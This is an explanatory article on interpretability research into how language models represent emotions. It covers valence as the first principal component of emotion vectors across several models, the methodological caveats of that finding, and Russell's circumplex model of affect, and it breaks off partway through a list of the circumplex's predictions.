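# Valence as the leading axis of emotion representations in language models

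## Emotion vectors, valence and principal components

When researchers average a language model's internal activity over texts about each of many emotions, the averages usually differ most along a line from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. They sometimes also differ, to a lesser extent, along a second line from calm to activated emotions.

Psychologists have long mapped human emotion words by valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). The reference study for language models is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic examined its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study found that the first principal component of the model's emotion vectors closely tracked human valence ratings.

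### Valence and arousal

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is; some rating studies call it pleasure. Arousal is how activated or calm the emotion is, regardless of valence. Excitement and calm are equally pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and calm is low. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, with anger high in arousal and sadness fairly low.

In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), the psychologist James Russell had 36 students sort 28 emotion words into categories, then computed each word's angle on a circle with pure pleasure at 0° and pure arousal at 90°. Excited came out at 48.6°, calm at 316.2° and sad at 207.5°, with angry in the unpleasant, aroused quarter. When people rated the same 28 words for valence and arousal, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.03, so the two are separate properties here.

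### From stories to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's list with information from the tokens before it and adds the result back to the list. A token's activation at a given layer is its list at that layer. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers, and each list holds 4,608 numbers. We can treat each list as a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions, and much research on how models work internally looks for directions in that space that correspond to a concept.

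An emotion vector is the average activation over texts about one emotion, minus an average over other emotions or over neutral texts. Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels each of them. They used 100 topics (a tenant receives an eviction notice, a neighbor wants to install a fence) and asked for 12 stories per topic for each emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behavior, dialogue and circumstances. Because every emotion had the same 100 topics, evictions and fences weigh equally in all the averages and largely cancel out when one average is subtracted from another.

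The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations. Within each story they averaged from the 50th token onward, on the reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. Averaging those results over an emotion's 1,200 stories gives a mean activation μₑ for emotion e. From this they subtracted m, the mean over all the emotions:

vₑ = μₑ − m

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being fiction written in English by Claude. It leaves the differences between the stories about one emotion and the rest.

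In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used 7,417 labeled texts from an existing dataset, covering eight emotions. For each emotion, they subtracted the mean of the other seven instead of the mean of all eight, which makes each vector 8/7 as long but doesn't change its direction.

One step remains, and it is less innocent. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that their vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To clean them, they had Claude write dialogues with no emotional content at all, found the directions along which activations varied most in those dialogues, kept enough directions to cover 50% of the variation, and deleted them from every emotion vector. Khan and colleagues write the same operation as a formula. If the columns of a matrix U are the neutral directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the cleaned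 vector is

ṽₑ = vₑ − UUᵀvₑ

where UUᵀvₑ is the part of the emotion vector that lies along the neutral directions. They also warn that neutral-component removal may throw away information about sentiment, meaning the positive or negative tone of a text. Emotionless prose can still describe good and bad outcomes, and if it does, a good–bad direction could be among the ones deleted.

The cleaning seems to matter little for valence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their qualitative results held without it. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the method on Gemma 2 27B with newly generated stories. The cleaning removed 18% of the variation among his vectors and raised the correlation between the leading direction and human valence ratings from 0.68 to 0.72. The 50% cut-off is a convention. *Language Models Act on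 Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a similar procedure that instead removes ten directions, estimated from 96 neutral passages.

This procedure yields a separate set of vectors at every layer. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly report results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where they had evidence that activations represent the emotion relevant to the words the model is about to produce. Hollowell used layer 31 of 46 to match that depth.

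The stories seem sound. Hollowell read 300 of his and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, though he was the only judge. Claude wrote the stories in both studies, which is a harder limitation to remove. Strictly, the vectors describe how a model represents emotion as Claude portrays it in short fiction.

### Principal component analysis

The method produces 171 vectors of several thousand numbers each, too many to inspect by eye. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces them to a few directions. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Each later component (PC2, PC3 and so on) is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

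A made-up example with four emotions and two coordinates shows the whole method. The last column gives each emotion's position along a line at 45° to the axes, which is another candidate for PC1.

| Emotion | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Position along the diagonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joy | 3 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Calm | 2 | −1 | 0.71 |
| Anger | −3 | 1 | −1.41 |
| Sadness | −2 | −1 | −2.12 |
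| Variance | 6.5 | 1 | 3.75 |

Each column averages zero, so its variance is the mean of its squared entries, which is (9 + 4 + 9 + 4) / 4 = 6.5 for the first coordinate and (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1 for the second. The two coordinates are uncorrelated in this example, so the variance along a line at angle θ to the first axis is 6.5 cos²θ + sin²θ. This is largest at θ = 0 and is 3.75 along the diagonal. PC1 is therefore the first coordinate and PC2 the second. PC1's variance share, the percentage of all the variation that lies along it, is 6.5 / 7.5, or 87%.

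In two dimensions, PC1 always explains at least half the variance. Real shares are much lower, and whether one is large depends on the number of emotions. Vectors with their mean subtracted sum to zero, so 171 of them can span at most 170 dimensions, and an even spread would give each component about 0.6% of the variance. The 26% that Sofroniew and colleagues report for PC1 is large by comparison. In a study of six emotions, 26% would be only slightly above the 20% that each component would get from an even spread over five dimensions.

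PCA uses only the emotion vectors, not valence ratings or the emotion words. This makes the finding interesting, because researchers can always find a valence direction if they use ratings to search for one. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) includes such a search, a regression that combines several components to predict the ratings as well as possible. A good fit in that regression shows that the vectors contain information about valence, but if PC1 follows valence, then valence is also the biggest difference among the vectors.

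Principal component analysis doesn't name the components or determine their signs. In the example, a PC1 that scored joy at −3 and anger at 3 would be equally valid. Hollowell therefore set the signs using anchor words chosen before making any comparison. He oriented PC1 so that words like "cheerful" and "happy" were positive and "afraid" and "miserable" were negative, and PC2 so that "furious" and "ecstatic" were positive and "calm" and "serene" were negative.

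Researchers call a principal component "the valence axis" after finding that it correlates with human ratings of valence. They compute Pearson's r between each emotion's position along PC1 and the average human valence rating of the same word. The value of r is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), a study of open models, also runs PCA first and then compares the results with the ratings, repeating both steps at every layer.

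### Where the human ratings come from

Everything that follows depends on those ratings, so it matters how people made them. Two sets of human norms (published average ratings of words) are used repeatedly.

Russell and Albert Mehrabian published the older set in 1977. It covers 151 emotion terms and draws on 300 respondents. According to Russell's 1980 paper, at least 27 people rated each word on a six-item scale for pleasure and another for arousal, placing it between pairs of opposites. Only 45 of the terms are also among the 171 emotions of Sofroniew and colleagues, and a correlation over 45 points is imprecise. Hollowell's correlation of 0.72 for valence has a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.85. Sofroniew and colleagues' figure for Claude, 0.81, lies inside that interval, so the difference between the two models may be just noise.

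The newer set is the NRC-VAD lexicon from National Research Council Canada, which rates terms for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control something is). The first version, published in Mohammad's 2018 paper *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, scored more than 20,000 English words by best–worst scaling, in which raters see a few words together and pick the highest and the lowest. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) added about 25,000 words and 10,000 phrases, and asked raters directly whether a term "is often associated with" positive or negative feelings, from 3 for very positive to −3 for very negative, with a parallel question about arousal. Mohammad sought nine raters per term, discarded everyone who got more than a fifth of the check questions wrong, and averaged the remaining ratings. Two random halves of the raters agreed almost perfectly,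 at 0.99 for valence and 0.98 for arousal. The lexicon covers 161 of the 171 emotions, so it is the better set by coverage alone.

NRC-VAD defines valence more broadly than the older norms do. Its instructions told raters to treat as positive a category that included pleasure, happiness, goodness, greatness, superiority and health, and to give the answer most English speakers would agree with. A component that correlates with NRC-VAD valence may therefore track how pleasant an emotion feels or how good the thing named by the word is, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. The older norms asked about pleasure, though their raters were also rating words rather than reporting their own moods.

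### Size, alignment and use

"Valence is the leading axis" combines two claims, that PC1 accounts for much of the variation and that PC1 closely follows valence. Many readers will also infer that the model uses the axis for something. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

The toy example shows that PC1 can explain most of the variance without aligning closely with valence. If joy and calm are scored 1 for valence and anger and sadness −1, PC1 correlates with valence at 0.98. Swapping the positions of calm and sadness leaves the same four points, so PC1 still explains 87% of the variance, but its correlation with valence drops to 0.20.

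In Hollowell's results, PC1 explained more of the variance in layers 12 to 21 than in layers 27 to 34 (35% on average versus 27%), but its correlation with human valence was lower (0.48 versus 0.74). *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), which covers models that take in images as well as text, rightly reports PC1's share of the variance separately from its correlation with valence. Across the paper's 21 sets of vectors, PC1's correlation with the Russell–Mehrabian valence ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.98.

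Neither number shows that a model relies on the axis. Khan and colleagues note that a model may encode emotional information without using it to make a prediction, and their results illustrate this. From eight emotion scores per text, a simple classifier could tell positive tweets from negative ones with about 89% accuracy in one small model and 91% in another. But when the researchers deleted the emotion directions while the models themselves were judging tweets, accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did after random deletions of the same size. The models depended slightly on those directions, perhaps because the same information was available elsewhere.

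To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on it. They can delete the direction or add it to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the "blissful" vector while it read descriptions of certain activities, and it then chose those activities more often. The "hostile" vector had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model uses those emotion vectors, but only indirect evidence about PC1, because each vector also contains much that is specific to its own emotion. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* comes closer to testing PC1 by adding a single valence direction, or its opposite, and comparing the effects with those of random directions of the same strength.

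Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, notes that no result of this kind settles whether a model feels anything. There is still disagreement about what the leading axis represents. On one reading, language models have recovered the circumplex, Russell's arrangement of emotions around a circle whose axes are valence and arousal. On the other, the axis reflects a distinction between good and bad that organizes much of language, including emotion words. The psychologist Charles Osgood found this pattern in ratings of all kinds of words.

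## Where pleasantness has been found to lead, and where it has not

Researchers have run close variants of this procedure on at least seven models, and in each of them PC1 tracks valence at some depth and for some texts. But in one model PC1 is almost unrelated to valence in the first half of the network, and in another it tracks valence closely up to layer 16 and then stops.

### The main results

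In Claude Sonnet 4.5, PC1 runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Sofroniew and colleagues give its share of the variance as 26% in a figure caption and 27% on the figures' axes. PC1 closely matches human valence ratings. They treated this result as a sanity check and didn't find it surprising, because they expected that even a simple text embedding model might show similar structure on the same stories.

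A language model can have a valence axis without any assistant training. Claude's extensive training as a helpful assistant might have taught it to sort things into pleasant and unpleasant. Hollowell avoided this problem by using the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google had trained only to predict text. The first principal component of the model's emotion representations explained 26.7% of the variance, and its correlation with the words' valence ratings was 0.72. He shuffled the ratings among the words 5,000 times, and no shuffle matched that correlation. "Optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful" were at the pleasant end of the component, and "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" were at the other.

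The close match between the two shares, 26.7% and about 27%, is less striking because only the model reading the stories changed. Hollowell used the same 171 words, and Claude wrote his stories too, from the same prompt.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* changed both the models that wrote the stories and the models that read them. It used Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model with 32 layers, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small open Google model with 42. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then read both collections. At the best layers, PC1 correlated with the NRC-VAD valence ratings at 0.72 to 0.83.

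*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* uses the broadest range of material: three collections of stories, two collections of photographs of real faces, a set of generated portraits and a set of generated scenes. It tests each of these seven sources on three models of about 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3), for 21 combinations of model and source, but it covers only six emotions, which are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

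| Model | Emotions | Source of texts or images | PC1's variance share | Correlation with valence | Norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | Stories by Claude | 26% or 27% | 0.81 | Russell–Mehrabian, 45 words |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 171 | Stories by Claude | 26.7% | 0.72 | Russell–Mehrabian, 45 words |
| Apertus-8B | 171 | Stories by Apertus | – | 0.72 at best layer | NRC-VAD |
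| Apertus-8B | 171 | Stories by Gemma-4-E4B | – | 0.76 at best layer | NRC-VAD |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | Stories by Apertus | – | 0.79 at best layer | NRC-VAD |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | Stories by Gemma-4-E4B | – | 0.83 at best layer | NRC-VAD |
| Three vision-language models | 6 | Three story sets, four image sets | 30–46% | 0.90 (median of 21) | Russell–Mehrabian, 6 words |

These correlations aren't directly comparable. Hollowell fixed his layer in advance, while the figures for Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B are the best of 31 and 40 layers, chosen using the same ratings they are scored against. The difference between 0.83 and 0.81 is therefore not evidence that valence is slightly stronger in Gemma-4-E4B than in Claude.

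The 0.90 is the highest number in the table but the least precise, since its 95% interval, based on six points, runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.99. The lowest of the 21 correlations was 0.47. With six emotions, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about a third of the time even if PC1 were unrelated to valence. Only happiness is clearly pleasant, four of the emotions are clearly unpleasant, and surprise can be either, so the correlation mostly measures whether PC1 separates happiness from the rest. The 21 results are also not independent, since they all use the same six emotions and three models.

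### Fewer emotions, larger shares

Small studies can report much larger shares. In *Under Pressure* (2026), PC1 explains 59.5% of the variance, more than twice the share in Claude. The paper analyzes only seven vectors from a small language model, one for each emotional framing of a prompt, such as threat, shame or encouragement. With so few vectors, an even split of the variance would give each component about 17%.

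To check that PC1 represented valence, the researchers subtracted the average vector for two positive framings from the average for three negative ones and compared the result with PC1. The cosine similarity was 0.951, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because five of the seven vectors used to compute PC1 were also used to compute the vector it was compared with.

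*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) has a better test for a small set of emotions. It computes PC1 from the averages for nine emotions, then uses it to score many individual items. In CLIP, an older OpenAI model that turns images into vectors, a PC1 built from about 450 images correlated at 0.64 with crowdworkers' valence ratings of 11,811 images, while random directions reached at most 0.11. I would put more weight on a correlation of 0.64 over thousands of images than on 0.90 over six emotions, though CLIP's image encoder isn't a language model.

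The finding also predates the work on Claude. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) describes a first component in language models that "strongly resembles a valence dimension" and a second that looks more like dominance than arousal. The paper calls these resemblances surface-level.

### How the result changes with depth

Most of these figures come from a single layer. The layer-by-layer results for Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B show how much the choice of layer can matter. The table gives PC1's correlation with valence at five depths.

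| Depth in the network | Apertus-8B, own stories | Apertus-8B, Gemma's stories | Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus's stories | Gemma-4-E4B, own stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About a quarter | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 38% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Half | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Two-thirds | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Last layer measured | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Correlations below about 0.15 are indistinguishable from zero here. At two-thirds depth, where Sofroniew and colleagues took their main results, PC1 correlates fairly well with valence in Apertus but not at all in Gemma-4-E4B. Someone who looked only at that depth would report that valence doesn't lead in Gemma-4-E4B.

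In Apertus, the correlation rises abruptly when the model processes its own stories, from 0.08 at layer 17 to 0.31 at layer 19 and 0.62 at layer 20. From layer 2 to layer 8, it stays between 0.0151 and 0.0154. It would probably vary more if PC1 were picking up something about emotion that the model was still computing. I suspect that one very large component appears at layer 2, passes through the following layers almost unchanged, and outweighs everything else. With Gemma's stories, the correlation drops from 0.37 at layer 1 to 0.09 at layer 2, which fits this explanation.

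If that's right, the early layers of Apertus may well contain valence information, but not on PC1. The large component might come from the opening of each story. Transformers often give extremely large values to the first token of a text, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* describes averaging over a story's tokens without mentioning any rule for skipping the first 50. This explanation is speculative, because removing the neutral components might be expected to remove such an effect.

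Gemma-4-E4B shows the opposite pattern. On its own stories, PC1's correlation with valence drops from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 and stays at or below 0.21 after that. Yet the emotions keep much the same arrangement across layers. Every pair of layers scored at least 0.73 on linear CKA, which is near 1 when two layers arrange the emotions in the same way and near 0 when the arrangements are unrelated.

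This can happen because PCA ranks directions by variance. In the earlier example with joy, calm, anger and sadness, the first coordinate had a variance of 6.5 and the second a variance of 1. Suppose a later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 2.6 and leaves the first unchanged. The second coordinate's variance is now 6.76, so it becomes PC1, and PC1's correlation with valence drops from 0.98 to 0, even though each emotion's position on the pleasant–unpleasant line is the same as before.

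Something similar may have happened in Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers infer that the valence information survives, but the PC1 correlations can't confirm this. A regression on several components at the later layers could test it.

Gemma 2 27B shows a third pattern, mentioned earlier, in which PC1's share of the variance is not largest where PC1 correlates most strongly with valence. In Hollowell's layer-by-layer results, that share is largest at layer 10, at 43%, compared with 26.7% at layer 31. It returns to about 42% at the last layer, but he warns against comparing the last few layers with the rest because the model rescales its activations there. PC1's correlation with valence is only about 0.45 to 0.55 in the early layers. It rises to a plateau from layer 27 to layer 43, with a peak of 0.75 at layer 34.

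Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of one quantity's variance that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. In the early layers, valence accounts for only 20% to 30% of the variance among emotions along PC1. Multiplying this by PC1's 43% share of the total variance at layer 10 suggests that valence accounts for about 9% to 13% of the total through PC1. The same calculation for layer 31 gives 14%, so valence accounts for at least as much of the total there, even though PC1's share is more than a third smaller. Arousal may account for some of the remaining variance along PC1 in the early layers, since at several of them it fits PC1 or PC3 better than PC2.

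Sofroniew and colleagues report that the arrangement of emotions in Claude is fairly stable from the early-middle layers onward. Given the Gemma-4-E4B results, this stability doesn't establish that PC1 follows valence in every one of those layers.

### Does the word list produce the result?

The PCA results depend on which 171 emotions are on the list. Hollowell noticed that 93 of them fall on the unpleasant half of Gemma 2's PC1, and asked whether the model skews emotions toward the unpleasant side or the list contains more unpleasant words.

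He predicted each emotion's position on PC1 from its NRC-VAD valence rating, using the 161 emotions that have one, and examined the errors. If Gemma 2 had a negative tilt of its own, most emotions would sit further toward the unpleasant end than their ratings predict. The median error was 0.05 standard deviations toward the pleasant end, and a statistical test found no sign of a tilt. The ratings put 101 of the 161 emotions on the unpleasant side, but only 88 were there, so the imbalance comes from the list of emotions.

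This answers a fairly narrow question well, but it doesn't show whether the list is also the reason that valence comes first, which seems to me the more serious worry. If a list has four emotions, each at a distance of 1 from the center, and one is purely pleasant, one purely unpleasant, one purely activated and one purely calm, then valence and arousal each account for half the variance. If two synonyms are added for the pleasant emotion and two for the unpleasant one, six of the eight words lie along the valence line, and its share of the variance rises to 75% even though the model hasn't changed.

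The list of 171 emotion words contains many near-synonyms. In Gemma 2, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, and those for "joyful" and "happy" have a similarity of 0.977. When Hollowell sorted the emotions into ten families, the fear family had 29 words and the exuberant joy family had 24. These two families are roughly at opposite ends of PC1.

Hollowell reports that the valence result is stable when he uses fewer emotions, and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* found a component that correlates with valence at up to 0.89 using only 27 emotions. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the list, but a random subset of the list has roughly the same balance of synonyms. A more direct test would keep one word from each group of near-synonyms and run the analysis again. The vision-language study comes closest to this test. It uses six emotions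 that aren't synonyms, and PC1 still usually separates happiness from the unpleasant ones. I think the list probably inflates PC1's share of the variance, but is less likely to be the whole reason valence is the leading axis.

### Stories and photographs

Removing the neutral component makes little difference to the valence result. The choice of story writer has a larger effect, but that effect varies by layer. It is small at the layers where PC1 follows valence best. At layer 23, Apertus scores 0.72 with its own stories and 0.75 with Gemma's, and at layer 13, Gemma-4-E4B scores 0.79 with Apertus's stories and 0.80 with its own. At layer 12, however, Gemma-4-E4B scores 0.06 with Apertus's stories and 0.77 with its own. Some of this variation is probably noise in the vectors, since there were only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 for Claude.

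The vision-language study gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same three collections for all three models. This table shows the range of correlations with valence across the models. The last column repeats the analysis using only stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL identified correctly.

| Story writer | All stories | Correctly identified stories only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 0.96–0.97 | 0.90–0.93 |
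| Qwen3-Max | 0.66–0.68 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.88–0.91 | 0.75–0.85 |

The three models agree closely with one another on each collection of stories, but the results differ between collections. Qwen3-Max's lower figure therefore reflects something about its stories, not about any one model reading them. Unclear stories may not be the explanation, because filtering them out improves the result for Qwen3-Max's collection but worsens it for the other two. With only six emotions, moving one or two is enough to shift the correlation substantially.

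The photographs are useful because no language model wrote them. On AffectNet, a large collection of real faces, the correlations were 0.85, 0.56 and 0.98 for the three models. On RAF-DB, another collection of real faces, they were between 0.47 and 0.57. When the researchers ranked the RAF-DB test images by how closely they matched Qwen3-VL's disgust vector, 46% of the top 50 were happy faces, 44% were neutral and only 8% showed disgust. This is a likely reason for the poor fit on RAF-DB, since a pleasant-to-unpleasant axis will fit badly if one of the four unpleasant emotions is near happiness.

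Hollowell also checked his vectors against text that Claude hadn't written for the purpose. He measured how strongly each emotion vector responded to each of 831,703 tokens from 723 documents, then tested whether vectors that point in similar directions also respond to the same tokens. Across 14,535 pairs of emotions, the two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.907.

I find this less reassuring than it looks. A vector's response to a token is the token's activation measured along that vector, so two vectors that point in nearly the same direction must respond to nearly the same tokens, whatever the text. If activations varied equally in all directions, the agreement would be perfect even on nonsense. Real activations vary more in some directions than others, so the test provides some evidence, but much of the agreement follows from the similarity of the vectors.

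### How much the recipe matters

A more general worry is that small technical decisions could change the overall results. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, examined twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with a base version and an assistant version from each of six families. For each model, Jeong computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 21 emotions and ranked the 210 pairs, then compared models by correlating their rankings.

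Agreement was high when the same method was used for every model. Correlations among the assistant versions of five of the families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Base and assistant versions of the same model correlated at about 0.92 or higher, which fits Hollowell's finding that the valence axis doesn't depend on assistant training.

Gemma-3 1B, the smallest model, was the exception. The agreement between its base version and every other model, including its own assistant version, was only about 0.2. Almost all activations in this model point the same way. Those for twenty unrelated neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", had an average cosine similarity of 0.997. The differences between emotions are tiny by comparison and easily lost in numerical error. Jeong recommends treating comparisons as unreliable when this average exceeds 0.95. Rescaling each model's similarities doesn't fix the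 problem, because it leaves the order of the pairs unchanged.

Jeong then varied the procedure within each of two models, the assistant versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is the correlation between the two rankings that a change produced.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model reads emotional passages, or writes its own | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Numbers stored with 16 bits, or 8 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
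| Eight settings for the writing method, all at once | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The eight settings include the number of prompts and samples, the layer, the token at which to read the activation, and whether to subtract the average over emotions or over neutral texts. Changing all of them together left essentially no agreement between the two arrangements of emotions. Jeong compared whole arrangements rather than PC1, but the result still bears on PC1. If valence had been the largest difference in both arrangements, pleasant emotions would have been close together in both, and the correlation would have been clearly above zero. So valence probably was not the largest difference in at least one of them.

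The disagreement between Jeong's two recipes may not mean that the field's results are arbitrary, because the eight settings that differed included the amount of text behind each vector. One recipe averaged 50 texts per emotion (ten from each of five prompts), while the other used one text from a single prompt. A vector based on one short text reflects what that text happens to be about as much as its emotion, so it's not surprising that the two disagreed. We can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the amount of text, because Jeong didn't vary the settings one at a time, and the paper's text and a figure caption describe one of the recipes differently.

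These problems affect the main valence results less, because those results all come from models reading finished material, usually with averages over many tokens and many examples. Hollowell compared vectors computed at 16-bit and 32-bit precision and found an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9999. However, the studies with 171 emotions share a word list, a story prompt and most of their method, which limits what their agreement can show. They are closer to repeated runs of one experiment on different models than to independent discoveries.

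### What 0.81 and 26% leave unexplained

The correlation between valence and Claude's PC1 positions over the 45 rated words is 0.81. Squaring this gives 0.66, so a straight-line fit to valence leaves about a third of the variation in those positions unexplained. PC1 itself accounts for only 26% of the variation among Claude's emotion vectors. If the 45 words are typical, valence accounts for about 0.66 × 26%, or 17%, of that variation through PC1. For Gemma 2 the figure is 14%. These aren't upper limits, because valence may also account for some of the variation along other components, but they are much lower than many people would expect on hearing that valence is the leading axis.

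A high correlation also does not show that PC1 is a graded scale. If the human ratings were spread evenly from very unpleasant to very pleasant, and PC1 only put every pleasant emotion at one point and every unpleasant emotion at another, the two would still correlate at 0.87, higher than the figure for Claude. Hollowell saw some sign of such grouping in the published plot of Claude's results, where a visible gap separates the most pleasant emotions from the rest. He suggests that this gap partly explains why Claude's correlation is higher than that of Gemma 2, whose pleasant emotions are more evenly graded. He was reading the plot by eye, without the underlying numbers.

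In Gemma 2, PC1 explains about twice as much of the variance as PC2, which accounts for 13.4%. PC3 accounts for 11.6%, and the three together cover 52%. The other 48% is spread over smaller components and presumably contains much of what distinguishes particular emotions, such as guilt and jealousy, from others that are about equally unpleasant.

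## The case for a recovered circumplex

Russell's circumplex model, which arranges emotions in a circle with valence and arousal as its axes, would have predicted much of this pattern. If language models arrange emotions along the same two axes, a natural explanation is that they learned to do so from the human writing they were trained on.

### Russell's circle

When Russell wrote, most psychologists described moods with six to twelve independent dimensions, such as sadness, anxiety and anger. He argued that there were just two, each running between opposites, and that every emotion word was a blend of both.

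His 36 students sorted 28 words into eight categories: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. They then placed the category names around a circle, with opposites facing each other and similar feelings side by side. Eight names can go around a circle in 2,520 different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images. Ten of the 36 students produced exactly the order he had predicted.

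To find each word's angle, he spaced the categories 45° apart and averaged the students' choices. The students put "happy" in pleasure 21 times, excitement 8, contentment 5 and arousal 2. Each choice can be drawn as an arrow of length one pointing at its category. The 36 arrows add up to 30.2 toward pleasure and 4.1 toward arousal, which gives an angle of 7.8°. The average arrow is 0.85 long, where 1 would mean that every student chose the same category. Across the 28 words, this length ranged from 0.71 to 0.97.

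| Part of the circle | Words in order |
| --- | --- |
| Pleasant and activated | happy 7.8°, delighted 24.9°, excited 48.6°, astonished 69.8°, aroused 73.8° |
| Unpleasant and activated | tense 92.8°, alarmed 96.5°, angry 99°, afraid 118°, frustrated 142° |
| Unpleasant and calm | miserable 188.7°, sad 207.5°, droopy 256.6°, tired 267.7° |
| Pleasant and calm | sleepy 271.9°, calm 316.2°, serene 328.6°, pleased 353.2° |

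(The whole-number angles come from applying the same arithmetic to the published counts.)

This task was almost certain to produce a circle, because its categories were already arranged on one. In the next task, which had no such restriction, another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words into 4, 7, 10 and then 13 groups of similar feelings. Russell analyzed the results with multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together on a map without assuming any particular shape. The misfit dropped from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, but only to 0.053 with three, so a third dimension added little. The two-dimensional map closely resembled the circle, as did a plot of the words' ratings for pleasure and arousal. Each of the three layouts accounted for 94% to 95% of the variance in the others.

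### Concepts and feelings

Those tasks measured people's knowledge of emotion words rather than their current feelings. To study feelings, Russell had 343 students rate how accurately each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. He then analyzed the same 28 words, using synonyms for two of them. Two components explained 45.8% of the variance, and the words again formed a rough circle, though "depressed", "sad" and "gloomy" moved closer to pure displeasure. The first two components of Claude's emotion vectors explain a similar share, about 41%, though for a much longer list of words.

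Pleasure and arousal correlated at 0.36 in the self-reports, compared with 0.03 in the ratings of the words. Russell's explanation was that two things can be distinct in meaning and still occur together in life. People may be delighted more often than they are tranquil, and bored more often than they are angry. Text contains information about both which emotions are alike in meaning and which tend to occur together, so a language model could learn either or some mixture.

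Russell concluded that the circle describes both ordinary people's concepts of emotion and their emotional experience. He thought the two matched because people use those concepts to interpret their own states before becoming aware of them as feelings. The case for language models depends only on the claim about concepts, which he called a "mental map of affective life".

In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalled first drawing the circle on a chalkboard as an undergraduate research assistant, based only on his own intuitions about which emotions were alike. A model could learn a similar arrangement of emotions from text without feeling anything, much as someone who has never been seasick can know that it's unpleasant.

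The map also seems stable enough for a model to learn. *Ousiometrics* compares Russell's word placements with Mohammad's ratings from about forty years later and finds general agreement, except for words related to aggression. *The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) reported that the same two dimensions appear in self-reported feelings, in ratings of facial expressions and in the meanings of emotion words across many cultures.

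### What a circumplex requires

"Circumplex" is a technical term that Guttman introduced in 1954 for variables that fall in a circular order. In its strict form, the similarity between two emotions depends only on the angle between them. If emotion i is at angle θᵢ and all emotions are equally far from the center, the simplest such rule is

similarity(i, j) = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two emotions at the same angle, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. On Russell's angles, "happy" and "excited" are 40.8° apart and have a similarity of 0.76, while "excited" and "tense" are 44.2° apart and have a similarity of 0.72. The scores are close even though the first pair differs mainly in arousal and the second mainly in valence, because the similarity depends only on the angle.

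A strict circumplex of this kind makes five predictions:

- Two dimensions are enough. Once you know the angles, no further property of the emotions affects how similar they are.
- All emotions lie at a similar distance from the center. Russell himself was more relaxed about this, and said "a disk or a wheel" would be a better image, because mild states belong nearer the middle.
- Emotions occupy the whole circle. They don't have to be evenly spaced, as *Linking Categorical and Dimensional Approaches to Assess Food-Related Emotions* points out, but a large empty stretch would leave only an arc. The widest gaps in Russell's data are about 45°.
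- Opposites are 180° apart. "Happy" and "miserable" come very close, at 180.9°.
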